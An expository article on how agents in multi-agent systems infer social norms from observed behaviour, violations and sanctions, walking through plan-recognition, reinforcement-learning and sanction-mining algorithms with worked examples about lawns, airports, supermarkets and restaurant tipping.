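# Learning norms from violations in multi-agent systems

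## What a violation can and cannot tell an observer

A multi-agent system is a collection of agents (programs, robots, people, or a mixture) that act in one environment and affect each other's results. Such systems usually need rules, or norms. A newcomer often has to work out the rules by watching the other agents, and some of them will be breaking the rules.

A norm is a group's rule that classifies behaviour as acceptable or not, and that agents are able to break. A prohibition forbids something, an obligation requires something, and permission is the status of whatever is neither forbidden nor required. Logicians also use "permitted" more broadly for any act that is not forbidden, including required acts, but the narrower sense is more useful to an observer because it picks out the acts on which the group has no rule. Prohibitions and obligations are interchangeable in deontic logic,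 the logic of duties, which the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews. Forbidding an act is equivalent to requiring its absence, written F*p* ↔ O¬*p*. Norms can also be conditional. In the thesis's simulated taxi world, F(stop | road) forbids stopping, but only on the road.

A violation is behaviour that is unacceptable under a norm in force, whether or not anyone notices it. A sanction is a response by other agents or an authority that penalises the violation or signals disapproval of it, such as a fine or a raised eyebrow. Sanctions matter to newcomers because, as *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) points out, they also show bystanders what counts as acceptable.

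The definition includes the words "able to break" because some constraints cannot be violated. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) takes from Jones and Sergot a distinction between regimentation, where agents cannot violate a constraint, and regulation, where they can and the system tries to get them to choose otherwise. A bank's software can refuse to let an account go below zero, but it cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more money than the account holds. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), the volume containing that chapter, gives the example of a station gate that opens only for a valid ticket, and adds that obligations cannot be enforced this way. A barrier can block an action, but nothing can make an autonomous agent perform one, so the system can only use rewards and penalties.

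Full regimentation makes violations impossible, so an observer has none to learn from, and a newcomer learns the limits by trying actions and finding them blocked. Norms leave forbidden actions physically possible. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a newcomer can discover a hidden rule in a simulated café or shop, where a forbidden move succeeds and is then publicly marked with disapproval. The newcomer therefore cannot infer what the group permits from what the environment allows. It also cannot guess the rule from its purpose, because the test uses arbitrary norms, which are enforced rules with no direct effect on anyone's welfare. The literature calls these "silly rules".

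A group cannot always tell newcomers its rules. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) list the obstacles: limited bandwidth, rules that nobody has made explicit, agents with no shared vocabulary, agents that lie, and rules that change. An observer may therefore have to infer which norms hold in the group, a process called norm identification. This changes the observer's beliefs without changing the rules.

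Norm revision is a change to the norm itself, made by the system, its designer or its members. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) starts from labelled traces (a trace is a recorded sequence of one agent's states or actions) and looks for the smallest change to the norms that would achieve the system's objective. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) distinguishes work done offline by a designer from work done while the system runs. A newcomer learning the norms can use a violation as evidence of what the rule is, while for a designer revising them, the same violation may be evidence that the rule is a bad one.

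In a static normative system, norms stay fixed while agents learn them, but in an evolving one they can appear, change or lapse during learning. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) make a related distinction in *Normative Multiagent Systems*. In their static systems, an action that the norms disallow in some situation stays disallowed whenever that situation recurs, whereas their dynamic systems can have different norms in peacetime and in wartime. Their own example has two customers who repeatedly make requests of one supplier at the same time, and a rule that the supplier serve each in turn. An observer who assumed a fixed order of priority would count a violation every other round.

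### Twenty people and a lawn

Suppose a newcomer on a bench beside a lawn sees twenty people pass. Eighteen take the path around it and two cut across the grass. A man scolds one of the two, a woman, but the newcomer is too far away to hear what he says. At least five explanations fit what the newcomer saw.

- A rule with offenders: the park forbids crossing, two people crossed anyway, and one of them got away with it.
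- A mere preference: there is no rule. The grass is wet, people like dry shoes, and the man who did the scolding happens to be fond of lawns.
- A rule with an exception: the park forbids crossing to everyone but its gardeners, and the walker who escaped the scolding was a gardener.
- A rule that has lapsed: the park used to forbid crossing. Most people still go round out of habit, and the scolder has not caught up.
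- A scolding for some other reason: the woman had dropped a wrapper, or she owed him money.

The wrapper explanation does not account for the eighteen who went round, so it is compatible with any of the others. But it removes the only evidence that pointed to the grass. For each pair of explanations, an observer can look for further evidence to tell them apart.

| Pair | Observation that would separate them |
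|---|---|
| Offenders or preference | A day when the path floods. If people merely liked the path, they take to the grass; under a rule most still look for a way round, and various strangers object to those who do not. |
| Offenders or exception | Gardeners crossing in full view of people who scold others. Repeated silence points to an exception. |
| Offenders or lapse | The same count some weeks later. Steady crossings and steady scoldings fit a live rule; more crossings and fewer scoldings fit a lapse. |
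| Offenders or other reason | Crossers who drop nothing. If some of them get a scolding, the grass matters. |
| Preference or exception | Who objects, and to whom. Several people scolding visitors but never gardeners fits a rule; one man scolding gardeners as well fits his private taste. |
| Preference or lapse | Old recordings, or a regular's memory, of frequent scoldings. Present behaviour may be identical. |
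| Preference or other reason | The same man facing the next crosser. A lover of lawns objects again. |
| Exception or lapse | Ordinary visitors crossing in full view. Scoldings mean the rule is alive for them. |
| Exception or other reason | An ordinary visitor who crosses and drops nothing. A scolding favours the rule with an exception. |
| Lapse or other reason | Someone who drops a wrapper on the path. A scolding there suggests that litter was the issue all along. |

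Few of these observations are conclusive, and most depend on events that a passive observer has to wait for. The flooded path is the important one, because it helps distinguish following a rule from doing what is convenient. Without something like it, a learner that treats regular behaviour as a sign of obligation will find far too many obligations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* criticises an earlier method by Scheutz and Little for this. Such a learner would correctly infer that shoppers must pay for the items they take, but it would also infer that people going to the tenth floor must take the lift rather than the stairs.

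An observer who is sure that a rule exists may still not know which rule it is. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of a traveller at a fork with two branches, where a prohibition on one branch has the same effect as an obligation to take the other. Similarly, an observer can't distinguish "keep off the grass" from "keep to the path" until somebody finds a third route, such as along the flower bed.

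Eighteen in twenty is also not the compliance rate, if that means the share of occasions on which people let the norm guide their choice. Someone who ignores the rule may still take the path because it leads where they are going. If such people cross half the time, two crossings suggest that there are four people who ignore the rule, and the compliance rate is nearer sixteen in twenty.

### Where the inference goes wrong

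Much of the difficulty comes from how strictly the learner states its hypothesis. A single crossing refutes "Nobody crosses", regardless of the eighteen careful walkers. The basic learner in Oren and Meneguzzi's *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) likewise rules out a prohibition once it sees an agent do what the prohibition would forbid. "Crossing is against the rules, and people sometimes do it" survives any single crossing, but the learner then has to compare how often people cross with how often they would if there were no rule. That comparison requires numbers, such as the odds that Cranefield and colleagues update after every journey.

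Silence after a violation is also weak evidence. Perhaps nobody saw the second crosser, or somebody did but didn't bother to respond. Cranefield and colleagues use separate probabilities for whether an observer notices a violation and whether an observer who has noticed it responds. If both were one half, three violations in four would draw no response, so one scolding for two crossings would not be surprising. They also allow a small chance of punishment unrelated to any norm, due to malice or the punisher's personal values.

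Even when a violation is sanctioned, the sanction may be hard to interpret. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, stress that human sanctions often take the form of silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which shows which rule was broken. Sometimes it is unclear whether a response is a sanction at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. The only way to punish a defection is to defect, so a record of moves does not show which defections were offences and which were punishments.

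Where nearly everyone obeys, an observer may see no sanctions. In Li and colleagues' account, compliant behaviour narrows the set of candidate rules, while a sanction is direct evidence about which move the community rejects. They address the possible lack of sanctions by putting at least one violator into every learning episode, but a newcomer in a real park is not guaranteed to encounter one.

Obligations raise a difficulty that prohibitions do not, although logic treats an obligation to do something as a prohibition on not doing it. A visitor who walks on forbidden grass breaks the rule when she steps on it. But if a park requires visitors to sign a book before they leave, a visitor who has not signed breaks the rule only when she walks out of the gate. Under the definitions Cranefield and colleagues use, an agent breaks "never go there" at the step on which it arrives, but breaks "go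 there at some point" only when the journey ends. An observer who sees only part of the journey therefore cannot tell whether the agent broke the second rule. A scolding at the gate is also likely to mislead the observer, because it comes right after the visitor did something else (walking out) and long after she passed the book.

Prohibitions that everyone obeys have the opposite problem, because they give an observer nothing to see. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri points out in *The Rules We Live By* (2006) that when nobody does something, an observer cannot tell whether a prohibition is the reason without finding out what people believe and expect. Foreigners, for example, learn not to stare at passers-by through trial and error.

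An observer will find it hardest to tell a breach of a norm from a change in it. A pedestrian crossing the road looks the same whether they are defying a rule still in force, acting after it has lapsed or campaigning to abolish it. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes driverless cars that break the speed limit for different reasons. One speeds on an empty road to save time and aims to go unnoticed. Another is carrying a passenger in a medical emergency and expects an institution to waive the fine. A third speeds because its owner wants everyone to see that he can afford the penalty. A speed camera would record the same offence in all three cases. The paper's fourth kind of disobedience is civil disobedience, as when activists openly post images that a platform prohibits, and accept the resulting ban, to get the rule changed.

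Slavkovik and colleagues sort these cases by the reasons an agent gives, whether it wants publicity, and its attitude to the sanction. In their scheme, only civil disobedience is recorded as a reason to reconsider the rule. This makes sense for an institution that can require offenders to explain themselves. The newcomer on the bench must rely mostly on how long a pattern lasts, and has to decide how long a run of unscolded crossings to watch before disregarding older evidence. This is again a question for a numerical model.

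### How a norm survives being broken

Bicchieri's account of social norms, probably the most widely used in philosophy, explains how a rule can exist even when many people break it. She defines social norms for situations of mixed motives, where people's interests conflict but all could gain from restraint. For example, everyone would like a lawn to have good grass but would also like to take the short cut across it.

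A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to this kind of situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it (for some people, the prospect of a sanction has to back up that expectation). Bicchieri calls these people conditional followers. The norm is actually followed only if enough of them hold both beliefs.

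A norm can therefore exist without being widely obeyed. Suppose that eighty of a hundred park users know the lawn rule and would keep it if they thought the others did. If only thirty of those eighty think so in a given week, and the other fifty cut across the lawn, the norm may still exist. Other violators will include people who never cared about the rule and people who make mistakes. Bicchieri sets no figure for "sufficiently large", but she expects tolerance of deviance to be greater for norms that are new or that people think unimportant.

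Her extreme case comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and returning favours. They mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and so create a debt. An observer would have seen neither compliance nor violation, even though the norm was the reason they worked at night.

Brennan and co-authors, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Bicchieri's, say a norm exists when a significant share of the group holds that people should act in a certain way and a significant share knows this. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* defines an action as normative when the community has a conventional pattern of sanctions supporting it, and *NormGym* uses a similar definition. A rule that nobody enforces can therefore be a norm on Bicchieri's account but not on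 the sanction-based accounts. A machine that learns from traces has good reason to rely on sanctions, because it can sometimes observe them but cannot observe expectations. But it will then miss unenforced norms, and it may mistake lax enforcement for the absence of a rule.

Bicchieri's conditions imply that visible violations can erode a norm as well as provide evidence about it. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical community with strict norms of honesty. If one cheat moves in, people respond with hostility and the norm survives. But if a large band of thieves arrives, people gradually stop expecting honesty from each other and lose their reason to be honest themselves. The norm then probably dies out, though no particular theft marks its end.

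## Learners that assume everyone obeys, and what one violation does to them

When a group keeps its rules, a newcomer sees few sanctions but many examples of obedience. Two methods of norm identification use only these examples. They infer norms from what the observed agents do and don't do, and assume that none of them ever breaks a rule. This assumption lets a newcomer learn quickly and without offending anyone, but a single offender can ruin what the newcomer has learned.

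### The routes nobody takes

Oren and Meneguzzi first presented their method at a workshop in 2013. A plan recogniser infers an agent's goal and plan from its actions, and a planner then lists the other plans that would have reached the same goal. An action may be forbidden if agents could have taken it on the way to their goal but never do, and it may be required if they take it every time.

The observer has to know in advance which plans are possible. Oren and Meneguzzi defend this assumption by arguing that possible plans depend largely on physical surroundings. A driver can know every road between two towns without knowing where the police strictly enforce the speed limit. Oren and Meneguzzi's norms apply within a task. For example, F(London | travel) forbids passing through London on a journey.

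The basic algorithm keeps three sets: suspected obligations (*O*), suspected prohibitions (*F*) and things it has cleared as definitely not forbidden (*C*). At the start *O* contains every possible obligation, and the other two are empty. For each journey it observes, the learner takes these steps:

1. It identifies the plan and lists everything the agent did or passed through (*D*).
2. It clears all of that, since an agent that never offends cannot have done anything forbidden: *C* ← *C* ∪ *D*.
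3. It drops any suspected obligation that the agent did not fulfil while pursuing the task: *O* ← *O* ∩ *D*.
4. It lists what the agent avoided, meaning whatever appears in the alternative plans but not in the actual one (*A*). These things become suspected prohibitions, except for any that the learner has already cleared: *F* ← (*F* ∪ *A*) \ *C*.

Suppose three airports link Aberdeen to Paris, and the rule against London is in force. If we leave out Aberdeen and Paris, which every traveller visits, the sets develop as follows.

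| Journey | Route | Cleared | Suspected prohibitions | Suspected obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amsterdam | Amsterdam | London, Dublin | Amsterdam |
| 2 | Dublin | Amsterdam, Dublin | London | none |
| 3 to 20 | Amsterdam or Dublin, nine times each | Amsterdam, Dublin | London | none |
| 21 | London | all three | none | none |
| 22 | Amsterdam | all three | none | none |

The learner needs only two journeys to find the rule, and it doesn't need to see anyone punished. When the twenty-first traveller breaks the rule, step 2 adds London to the cleared set and step 4 removes it from the suspects. The traveller on journey 22 avoids London, so step 4 makes it a suspect again but removes it in the same operation. Because nothing ever leaves the cleared set, no number of later obedient journeys would bring the prohibition back. The same happens with obligations. If the group had required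 a stop in Amsterdam, one traveller skipping it would have removed that rule permanently.

More data therefore makes the learner more likely to discard a prohibition. If each journey independently has a 1% chance of violating a given prohibition, the learner has about a 37% chance of retaining it after 100 journeys and about a 1 in 23,000 chance after 1,000.

The same thing can happen when everyone obeys, if the observer misreads a move. Lazzarin (2013) tested the basic algorithm in *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems*, a master's thesis that Oren supervised. The simulated network had 16 junctions and 30 permitted one-way roads, with five forbidden roads added at random in each of 40 trials. Three drivers made about 400 moves per trial and never used a forbidden road. An observer that saw every move found nearly all five prohibitions, with at most two false alarms. It found 3.7 on average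 when it saw only every second move, 1.4 when it saw every third, and usually one or none when it saw every fourth.

In one of Lazzarin's examples, a driver goes from junction 9 to junction 11 through junction 10, but the observer sees only the two ends. The route through 13 fits equally well, so the plan recogniser picks between them at random. If it picks 13, the learner permanently concludes that the forbidden road from 9 to 13 is allowed, even though the driver never took it.

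There were also false alarms, almost always about the same few roads, which were legal but inconvenient. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that their method ignores how inconvenient different actions are, so it can mistake an inconvenient route for a forbidden one. It can also report a permitted place as forbidden when every road to it is forbidden, although they point out that this does no harm to an agent that obeys the rules.

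### Counting instead of deleting

Oren and Meneguzzi's second version tries to tolerate violations by keeping two counts for every possible norm, one for and one against. It accepts a norm when the ratio of for to against exceeds a threshold. It also accepts a prohibition that has no evidence against it, and if the same thing is both required and forbidden, it discards both norms. After the twenty-first journey, London has 20 avoidances and one visit, a ratio of 20, which should be enough to keep the prohibition.

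As printed, however, the algorithm still discards the prohibition on going through London. The pseudocode counts evidence for an obligation whenever an agent does something, but it never counts evidence against one. The single trip through London therefore makes London look obligatory as well as forbidden, and the learner discards both norms. This is presumably a mistake, and it can be fixed by counting every journey that reaches the goal without going through London as evidence against an obligation to go there. The obligation then has one journey for it and 20 against, so the learner keeps the prohibition.

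Even the repaired version needs a well-chosen threshold. If travellers use four permitted routes equally often, each route has three avoidances for every visit, because there are three other ways to go. With both thresholds at one half, the value Cranefield and colleagues used when they tested this version, the learner would classify all four routes as forbidden. The ratio does not account for how often people would take a route if there were no rule about it.

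The learner also needs a lot of memory, because it keeps counts for every possible norm, including norms about states, and a state is a combination of facts. Twenty true-or-false facts give more than a million states. With 50 tasks in which a norm could apply, there are over 50 million possible prohibitions and as many obligations. Oren and Meneguzzi suggest compressing the lists, but Cranefield and colleagues judge the extension too memory-intensive for any domain of reasonable size. Oren and Meneguzzi report no test of the extension. The one trial they mention, an unpublished simulation of a road network, used an earlier version of the method, which found the right norms when every driver obeyed.

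### The supermarket

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) describes a stricter learner that does not use plan recognition and treats each step separately. When the learner first sees an agent take some action in a given state, it records that action as obligatory there. If it later sees a different action in the same state, it reclassifies both as permitted. It treats anything it has not seen as forbidden. Scheutz and Little call this "maximally conservative" and concede that an apparent obligation may just be the best thing to do in that state.

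The newcomer then learns its task by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. It experiments only in situations where it has seen others take more than one action, and otherwise it copies what it has seen them do. If the teachers never broke a rule and actions always have their intended effect, its experiments cannot break one either.

Scheutz and Little tried this in a simulated supermarket, where the first task was to walk to the shopping baskets from anywhere in the shop. The floor has 437 squares, of which 88 are either inaccessible or already next to the baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had recorded an obligatory action for 278 of the other 349, which left it little to decide. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which lost points for every violation, needed around 1,500 attempts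 to do well. Scheutz and Little also tried inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. That took about 50 hours on this simple task, and the rewards it recovered contained no information about the norms.

On a full shopping trip, the norm learner committed no violations, while an ordinary reinforcement learner could commit more than 50 per attempt early in training, including collisions with shelves and other shoppers.

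This comparison does not count the teacher's training as part of the norm learner's. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learner that had practised for 2,500 attempts, with a penalty of 50 points per violation, so many of the violations had already happened during the teacher's training. People who already know how to behave in a supermarket would supply demonstrations without that training. But the speed advantage applies to a newcomer with good teachers available. In the basket task, the teacher was also the ordinary learner in the comparison, so its slow training counts against the ordinary method but not against the norm learner.

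The 278 obligations aren't really norms either. The simulation monitors twelve norms, such as not leaving with unpaid food and not taking more than one cart, and none of them requires anyone to walk north from a particular square. Most of the "obligations" record the teacher's preferred route, which is a habit rather than a duty, as in the earlier example of the lift and the stairs. This does no harm when the goal is to reach the baskets, but it makes the obligations a poor guide to the shop's rules.

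A second algorithm compares whole journeys to find more general duties. It identifies the places that both shoppers visited and checks which facts changed between one shared place and the next. From two complete trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These look much more like rules, but with only two journeys to compare, half the evidence would have come from a violation if one shopper had stolen.

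### One shopper leaves by the wrong door

One of the twelve norms forbids leaving through the entrance. Suppose the entrance is one step west of a square and the exit is several steps south of it, and the first algorithm's input is 1,000 shoppers who have paid and are on their way out.

1. The first shopper goes south. The learner has no record for this square, so south becomes obligatory. West is forbidden because nobody has gone that way.
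2. The next 998 shoppers go south, and nothing changes.
3. The last shopper goes west and out through the entrance. West is a new action in a square that already has a record, so the learner cancels the obligation and lists both directions as permitted.

More shoppers going south would change nothing, because south is already on the permitted list and the algorithm has no step for restoring an obligation. It also keeps no counts, so a 999-to-1 split gives the same result as a 500-to-500 split.

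The effect on the newcomer's behaviour is worse than in the London case, where the learner lost a prohibition but nothing pushed it towards London. The newcomer goes on to learn by trial and error which permitted action earns more. If it loses a point for every step, as in Scheutz and Little's set-up, and the task counts either door as leaving, it earns more by leaving through the entrance. It would then break the rule on every visit after seeing one person in a thousand do so.

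If the offender comes first, the learner records going west as an obligation and makes the newcomer go west until a second shopper goes another way. On a busy square, that soon happens. But an offender may also enter places where law-abiding shoppers never go, such as behind a counter, and there every step of the offence stays obligatory.

### Where obedience is a reasonable assumption

Watching obedient agents lets a newcomer learn norms without violating them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* notes in its review of the field that learning by trial and error is simple and usually efficient, but that the learner commits several violations before it finds the right behaviour. This may rule out trial and error where a violation could injure someone.

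Many learners in robotics assume that every demonstration obeys the rules, and engineers can often choose who gives the demonstrations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer a robot's unknown limits only from demonstrations that respect them, because collecting examples of unsafe behaviour can itself be dangerous. Their program first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then simulates small departures from the expert's behaviour that would have earned more reward. Since the expert passed up that reward, the program treats those departures as probable breaches of a limit.

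This is better evidence than Oren and Meneguzzi's learner has. An observer learns more from seeing everyone avoid a short cut than from seeing everyone avoid an inconvenient road, which they have reason to avoid anyway. The inference requires near-optimal experts, and in the main version the program must also know what they are being rewarded for. In simulated control tasks, the method recovered the limits more accurately than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings, using less data, none of it unsafe. The experts were certain to obey, because their movements were solutions to an optimisation problem that had the limits built in. Recordings of carefully vetted human operators might come close to that level of obedience, unlike recordings of ordinary traffic.

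Oren and Meneguzzi write that their basic method is accurate only when no agent violates a norm, a condition they call unrealistic. They also note that a rational agent will break a norm when the benefit exceeds the penalty, but they leave modelling such agents to future work.

Scheutz and Little also discuss imperfect teachers, but only inefficient ones. If one shopper takes a roundabout way to the baskets and another takes a roundabout way to the till, the learner can combine the better half of each trip and outperform both. Scheutz and Little require all teachers to follow the norms, and their section on limitations covers unpredictable environments and unfamiliar shops, not teachers who break the norms. The learner improves on inefficient teachers by treating any disagreement between them as freedom to choose, which is also how the wrong door became permitted.

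*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) describes a learner that is less affected by a single violation. Its example is a visitor to a library who sees people reading, a sign forbidding talk, some people talking anyway and a child running between the shelves. The method gives each source a weight for reliability and each norm a range of belief between 0 and 1. New evidence shifts the range by a weighted average. If that evidence has a weight of one tenth, one contrary observation lowers a belief of 0.9 to 0.81, and later observations can raise it again. The running child would therefore weaken the norm without deleting it. However, the researchers tested the method on survey answers about photographs of places such as libraries and boardrooms, and they weighted every respondent equally, so the test did not show whether a learner can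 work out for itself which strangers are reliable.

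## Learning rules from who gets punished

The learners described so far ignore punishment. *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) describes an observer that starts from a sanction and looks back over the events before it. This observer can still learn a norm that is often broken, as long as somebody sanctions violations.

Their simulated agents walk around a park, eat, and sometimes drop litter. A few of them disapprove of littering and may shout or shake their heads at a litterer. The observer works in five steps:

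1. It records every event it can see, with the time and the agents involved, and forgets events older than a set limit.
2. It picks out the sanctions. The designers assume that it already recognises shouting and head-shaking as disapproval.
3. For each sanction, it extracts the last few events involving the punisher and the offender. The number of events is the window size.
4. It searches the extracts for events, or sequences of events, that appear in at least a certain share of them. These become candidate norms.
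5. It asks a nearby agent whether the top candidate is a norm here. If the answer is no, it asks about the next one. After a yes it still works through the list, in case several norms hold at once.

The third step helps when an agent's dealings with others overlap. In *A data mining approach to identify obligation norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues describe a bidder who wins an item, fails to pay, and wins another item from a second seller before the first seller reprimands him. Keeping only the events between the bidder and the first seller removes the second purchase, which had nothing to do with the reprimand.

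The fourth step, called the Candidate Norm Inference algorithm, adapts association-rule mining. Shops use this technique to find products that customers buy together. Here it looks for events that occur together with sanctions. It starts with single events and builds longer sequences only from those that reached the threshold. Order matters, so "eat, then litter" is a different candidate from "litter, then eat". A sequence can also repeat an event, because a park's norms might allow one dropped wrapper but not two.

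### Littering: an event that happened

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013) developed the method for prohibitions in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*. Their worked example uses ten extracts of three events each. Eating, littering and the sequence "eat, then litter" appear in all ten extracts, "litter, then eat" in five, and walking in four. With a 50% threshold, the candidate prohibitions are eating, littering and both sequences. Raising the threshold to 100% removes "litter, then eat", but eating still scores as high as littering.

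People in parks usually drop litter after eating, so eating comes before most scoldings too. The algorithm measures what share of sanctions came after a given event. To tell whether eating or littering is being punished, an observer needs the share of episodes containing each event that ended in a sanction, which data miners call the confidence of a rule. A rule's support is the share of all episodes that contain both the event and a sanction.

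Suppose the ten scoldings came from a day with 80 visitors, all of whom ate. Forty dropped their litter and forty used a bin. Eating and littering then have the same support, 10 in 80. But the confidence is 25% for littering (10 in 40) and 12.5% for eating (10 in 80). Since 12.5% is also the rate of scolding among all visitors, knowing that somebody ate doesn't help the observer predict whether they were scolded. The prohibition algorithm cannot make this comparison, because it extracts only the episodes that ended in a sanction. It chooses between eating and littering in its fifth step, by asking someone.

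The 2010 version tried to remove irrelevant events by deleting any type of event that made up more than a set share of recorded events. This removes walking, but it would also remove littering in a park where people litter constantly. The 2013 version omits this step.

Both versions simulated a park with 100 agents: 50 who never littered, 46 who did, and four who punished litterers. In the 2013 run, one observer had seven candidate rules at a threshold of 25%, five at 50%, and three at 100%, which were eating, littering, and "eat, then litter". In the equivalent 2010 run, littering appeared in only half of the observer's extracts, presumably because other events had pushed it out of the window before the punishment. At 100%, the only candidate left was eating, which nobody was punishing. Raising the threshold therefore shortens the list, but it can also remove the true rule while keeping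 a false one.

The observer depends heavily on the answers it gets. When agents in the 2013 simulation could ask only the four punishers, all of them had identified the norm by iteration 91. When they could ask any agent that already held the norm, this took seven iterations. The faster result partly measures how quickly agents pass the norm on, since most of those confirming it would have learned it from another agent.

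It also shows how observers can mistake one agent's taste for a rule. The punishers in these simulations act on what Savarimuthu and colleagues call personal norms, which other agents need not share. If a man who hates littering shouts often enough, observers adopt a candidate norm against littering, he confirms it, and they then confirm it to others. Under definitions of a norm based on sanctions, this may be how a norm begins. But an observer who wants to know what the group thought beforehand will get the wrong answer.

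*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* gives two reasons for a newcomer to watch other agents before asking them about the rules. The full list of a society's norms may be long and mostly irrelevant, and the agent answering may lie. A newcomer that has watched first can ask only about the rules that fit what it saw, though a liar can still confirm the wrong one. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest checking by asking several agents, or by trying the action that may be prohibited and seeing what happens. The second test doesn't depend on other agents' honesty, but the newcomer may break a rule by running it.

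Some prohibitions apply only under certain conditions. A park might forbid littering only within 50 metres of a bin, because anyone that close can walk to it. In *Identifying Conditional Norms in Multi-agent Societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues have an observer estimate this limit as the greatest distance from a bin at which it has seen someone punished. The observer raises its estimate if a neighbour reports a greater distance. If punishers never make mistakes, the estimate approaches the true limit from below, so an observer whose estimate is 25 metres may drop litter at 30 metres and be scolded.

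### Tipping: an event that did not happen

A waiter who shouts at a customer for not tipping is punishing an omission. An observer who searches the events before the shout will find only ordering, eating and paying, none of which breaks a rule. To find the missing action, the observer has to compare the meals that ended in shouting with the meals that did not. *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) presents an algorithm, Obligation Norm Inference, that makes this comparison.

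| Customer | What the observer records | Did the waiter shout? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | order, eat, pay, leave | yes |
| 2 | order, eat, coffee, pay, leave | yes |
| 3 | order, eat, pay, leave | no |
| 4 | order, eat, coffee, pay, tip, leave | no |
| 5 | order, eat, coffee, pay, tip, leave | no |
| 6 | order, eat, pay, tip, leave | no |

The algorithm first separates the two punished meals from the four unpunished ones and looks for sequences that the punished meals share, including "pay, leave". It then collects every unpunished meal in which the customer paid and later left, here all four, and looks for longer sequences that add something to "pay, leave". Three of the four (75%) contain "pay, tip, leave", and two (50%) add coffee. With a threshold between those figures, tipping becomes a candidate and coffee does not, and the observer asks a neighbour whether customers must tip after paying.

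Support and confidence give the same ranking. For an obligation, they count the meals where the event was missing.

| Candidate rule | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers must tip | 2 of 6 meals had no tip and a shout (33%) | 2 of the 3 meals without a tip (67%) |
| Customers must have coffee | 1 of 6 meals had no coffee and a shout (17%) | 1 of the 3 meals without coffee (33%) |
| Customers must not pay | 2 of 6 meals had a payment and a shout (33%) | 2 of the 6 meals with a payment (33%) |

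The waiter shouted after a third of all meals, so coffee and paying have no connection with the shouting. But the prohibition algorithm would give paying a perfect score, because both punished customers had paid. To avoid such false prohibitions, Savarimuthu and colleagues recommend in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* that an observer looking for both types of norm should infer the obligations first, though they leave this to future work. In the same year, Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2013) proposed a single algorithm for both types in *Obligation and Prohibition Norms Mining Algorithm for normative multi-agent systems*.

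Customer 3 didn't tip and got away with it, which is why tipping scored 75% and not 100%. Unpunished violations are more of a problem for this algorithm than for the prohibition one, which never looks at them. The simulated restaurant had 25 customers who always tipped, 21 who never did, and four waiters who punished non-tippers only some of the time. If everyone eats there equally often and waiters object to a share *q* of the meals without a tip, the share of unpunished meals that include a tip is

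25 / (25 + 21(1 − *q*)).

One of the experiments used a threshold of 80%. The formula reaches that level only when *q* is about 0.7, meaning that waiters object to roughly seven in ten missing tips. If waiters objected less often, an observer would need a lower threshold to learn the rule, or a short run of meals in which few non-tippers happened to go unpunished.

### How far back to look

The restaurant experiments also varied how many events before the sanction the observer considered. Savarimuthu and colleagues ran the inference 20 times at each setting and counted how often tipping was the only candidate norm.

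| Window size | Runs in which tipping was the only candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 event | 5% |
| 2 events | 30% |
| 3 events | 55% |
| 5 events | 85% |

With a window of one, tipping was one of several candidates in another 65% of runs and missing from the remaining 30%. The observer had about four candidates to ask about each time, compared with one when the window was five. A longer window lets the observer compare more of each meal, which leaves fewer possible explanations for the shout.

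Increasing the window from five events to ten brought no further improvement, because at most five events (arriving, ordering, eating, paying and leaving) come before a sanction in this restaurant, so every event in the window was part of the same meal. In a place where people do many unrelated things, a long window would also include irrelevant events, and the simulation doesn't measure how much harm they would do.

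The obligation algorithm has two thresholds, one for the sequences that punished meals share and one for the additions in unpunished meals. With both at 100%, an observer had nine candidate norms. Lowering one threshold to 50% gave 35 or 37, depending on which, and lowering both gave 57. The observer may have to ask a neighbour about each extra candidate, so Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest starting with high thresholds and lowering them only if no norm is found.

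An observer can adjust its memory in the same way. Agents that kept only the last five time steps needed 99 rounds of inference to find the tipping norm, compared with 28 when they could lengthen their memory after each failure. Agents that could see further across the room also found the norm sooner, because they witnessed more sanctions.

### When the punishers stop, leave or come back

Norms in these simulations can change while agents are learning them, so agents repeat the inference at intervals and discard any norm they no longer find. Savarimuthu and colleagues tested this in the restaurant by having the waiters stop punishing at iteration 300 and resume at 600. Agents rechecked each norm after 50 iterations. They began to drop the tipping norm at about iteration 400, and by 500 none held it. After the waiters resumed, some agents had found the norm again by iteration 700, and all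 had by 850.

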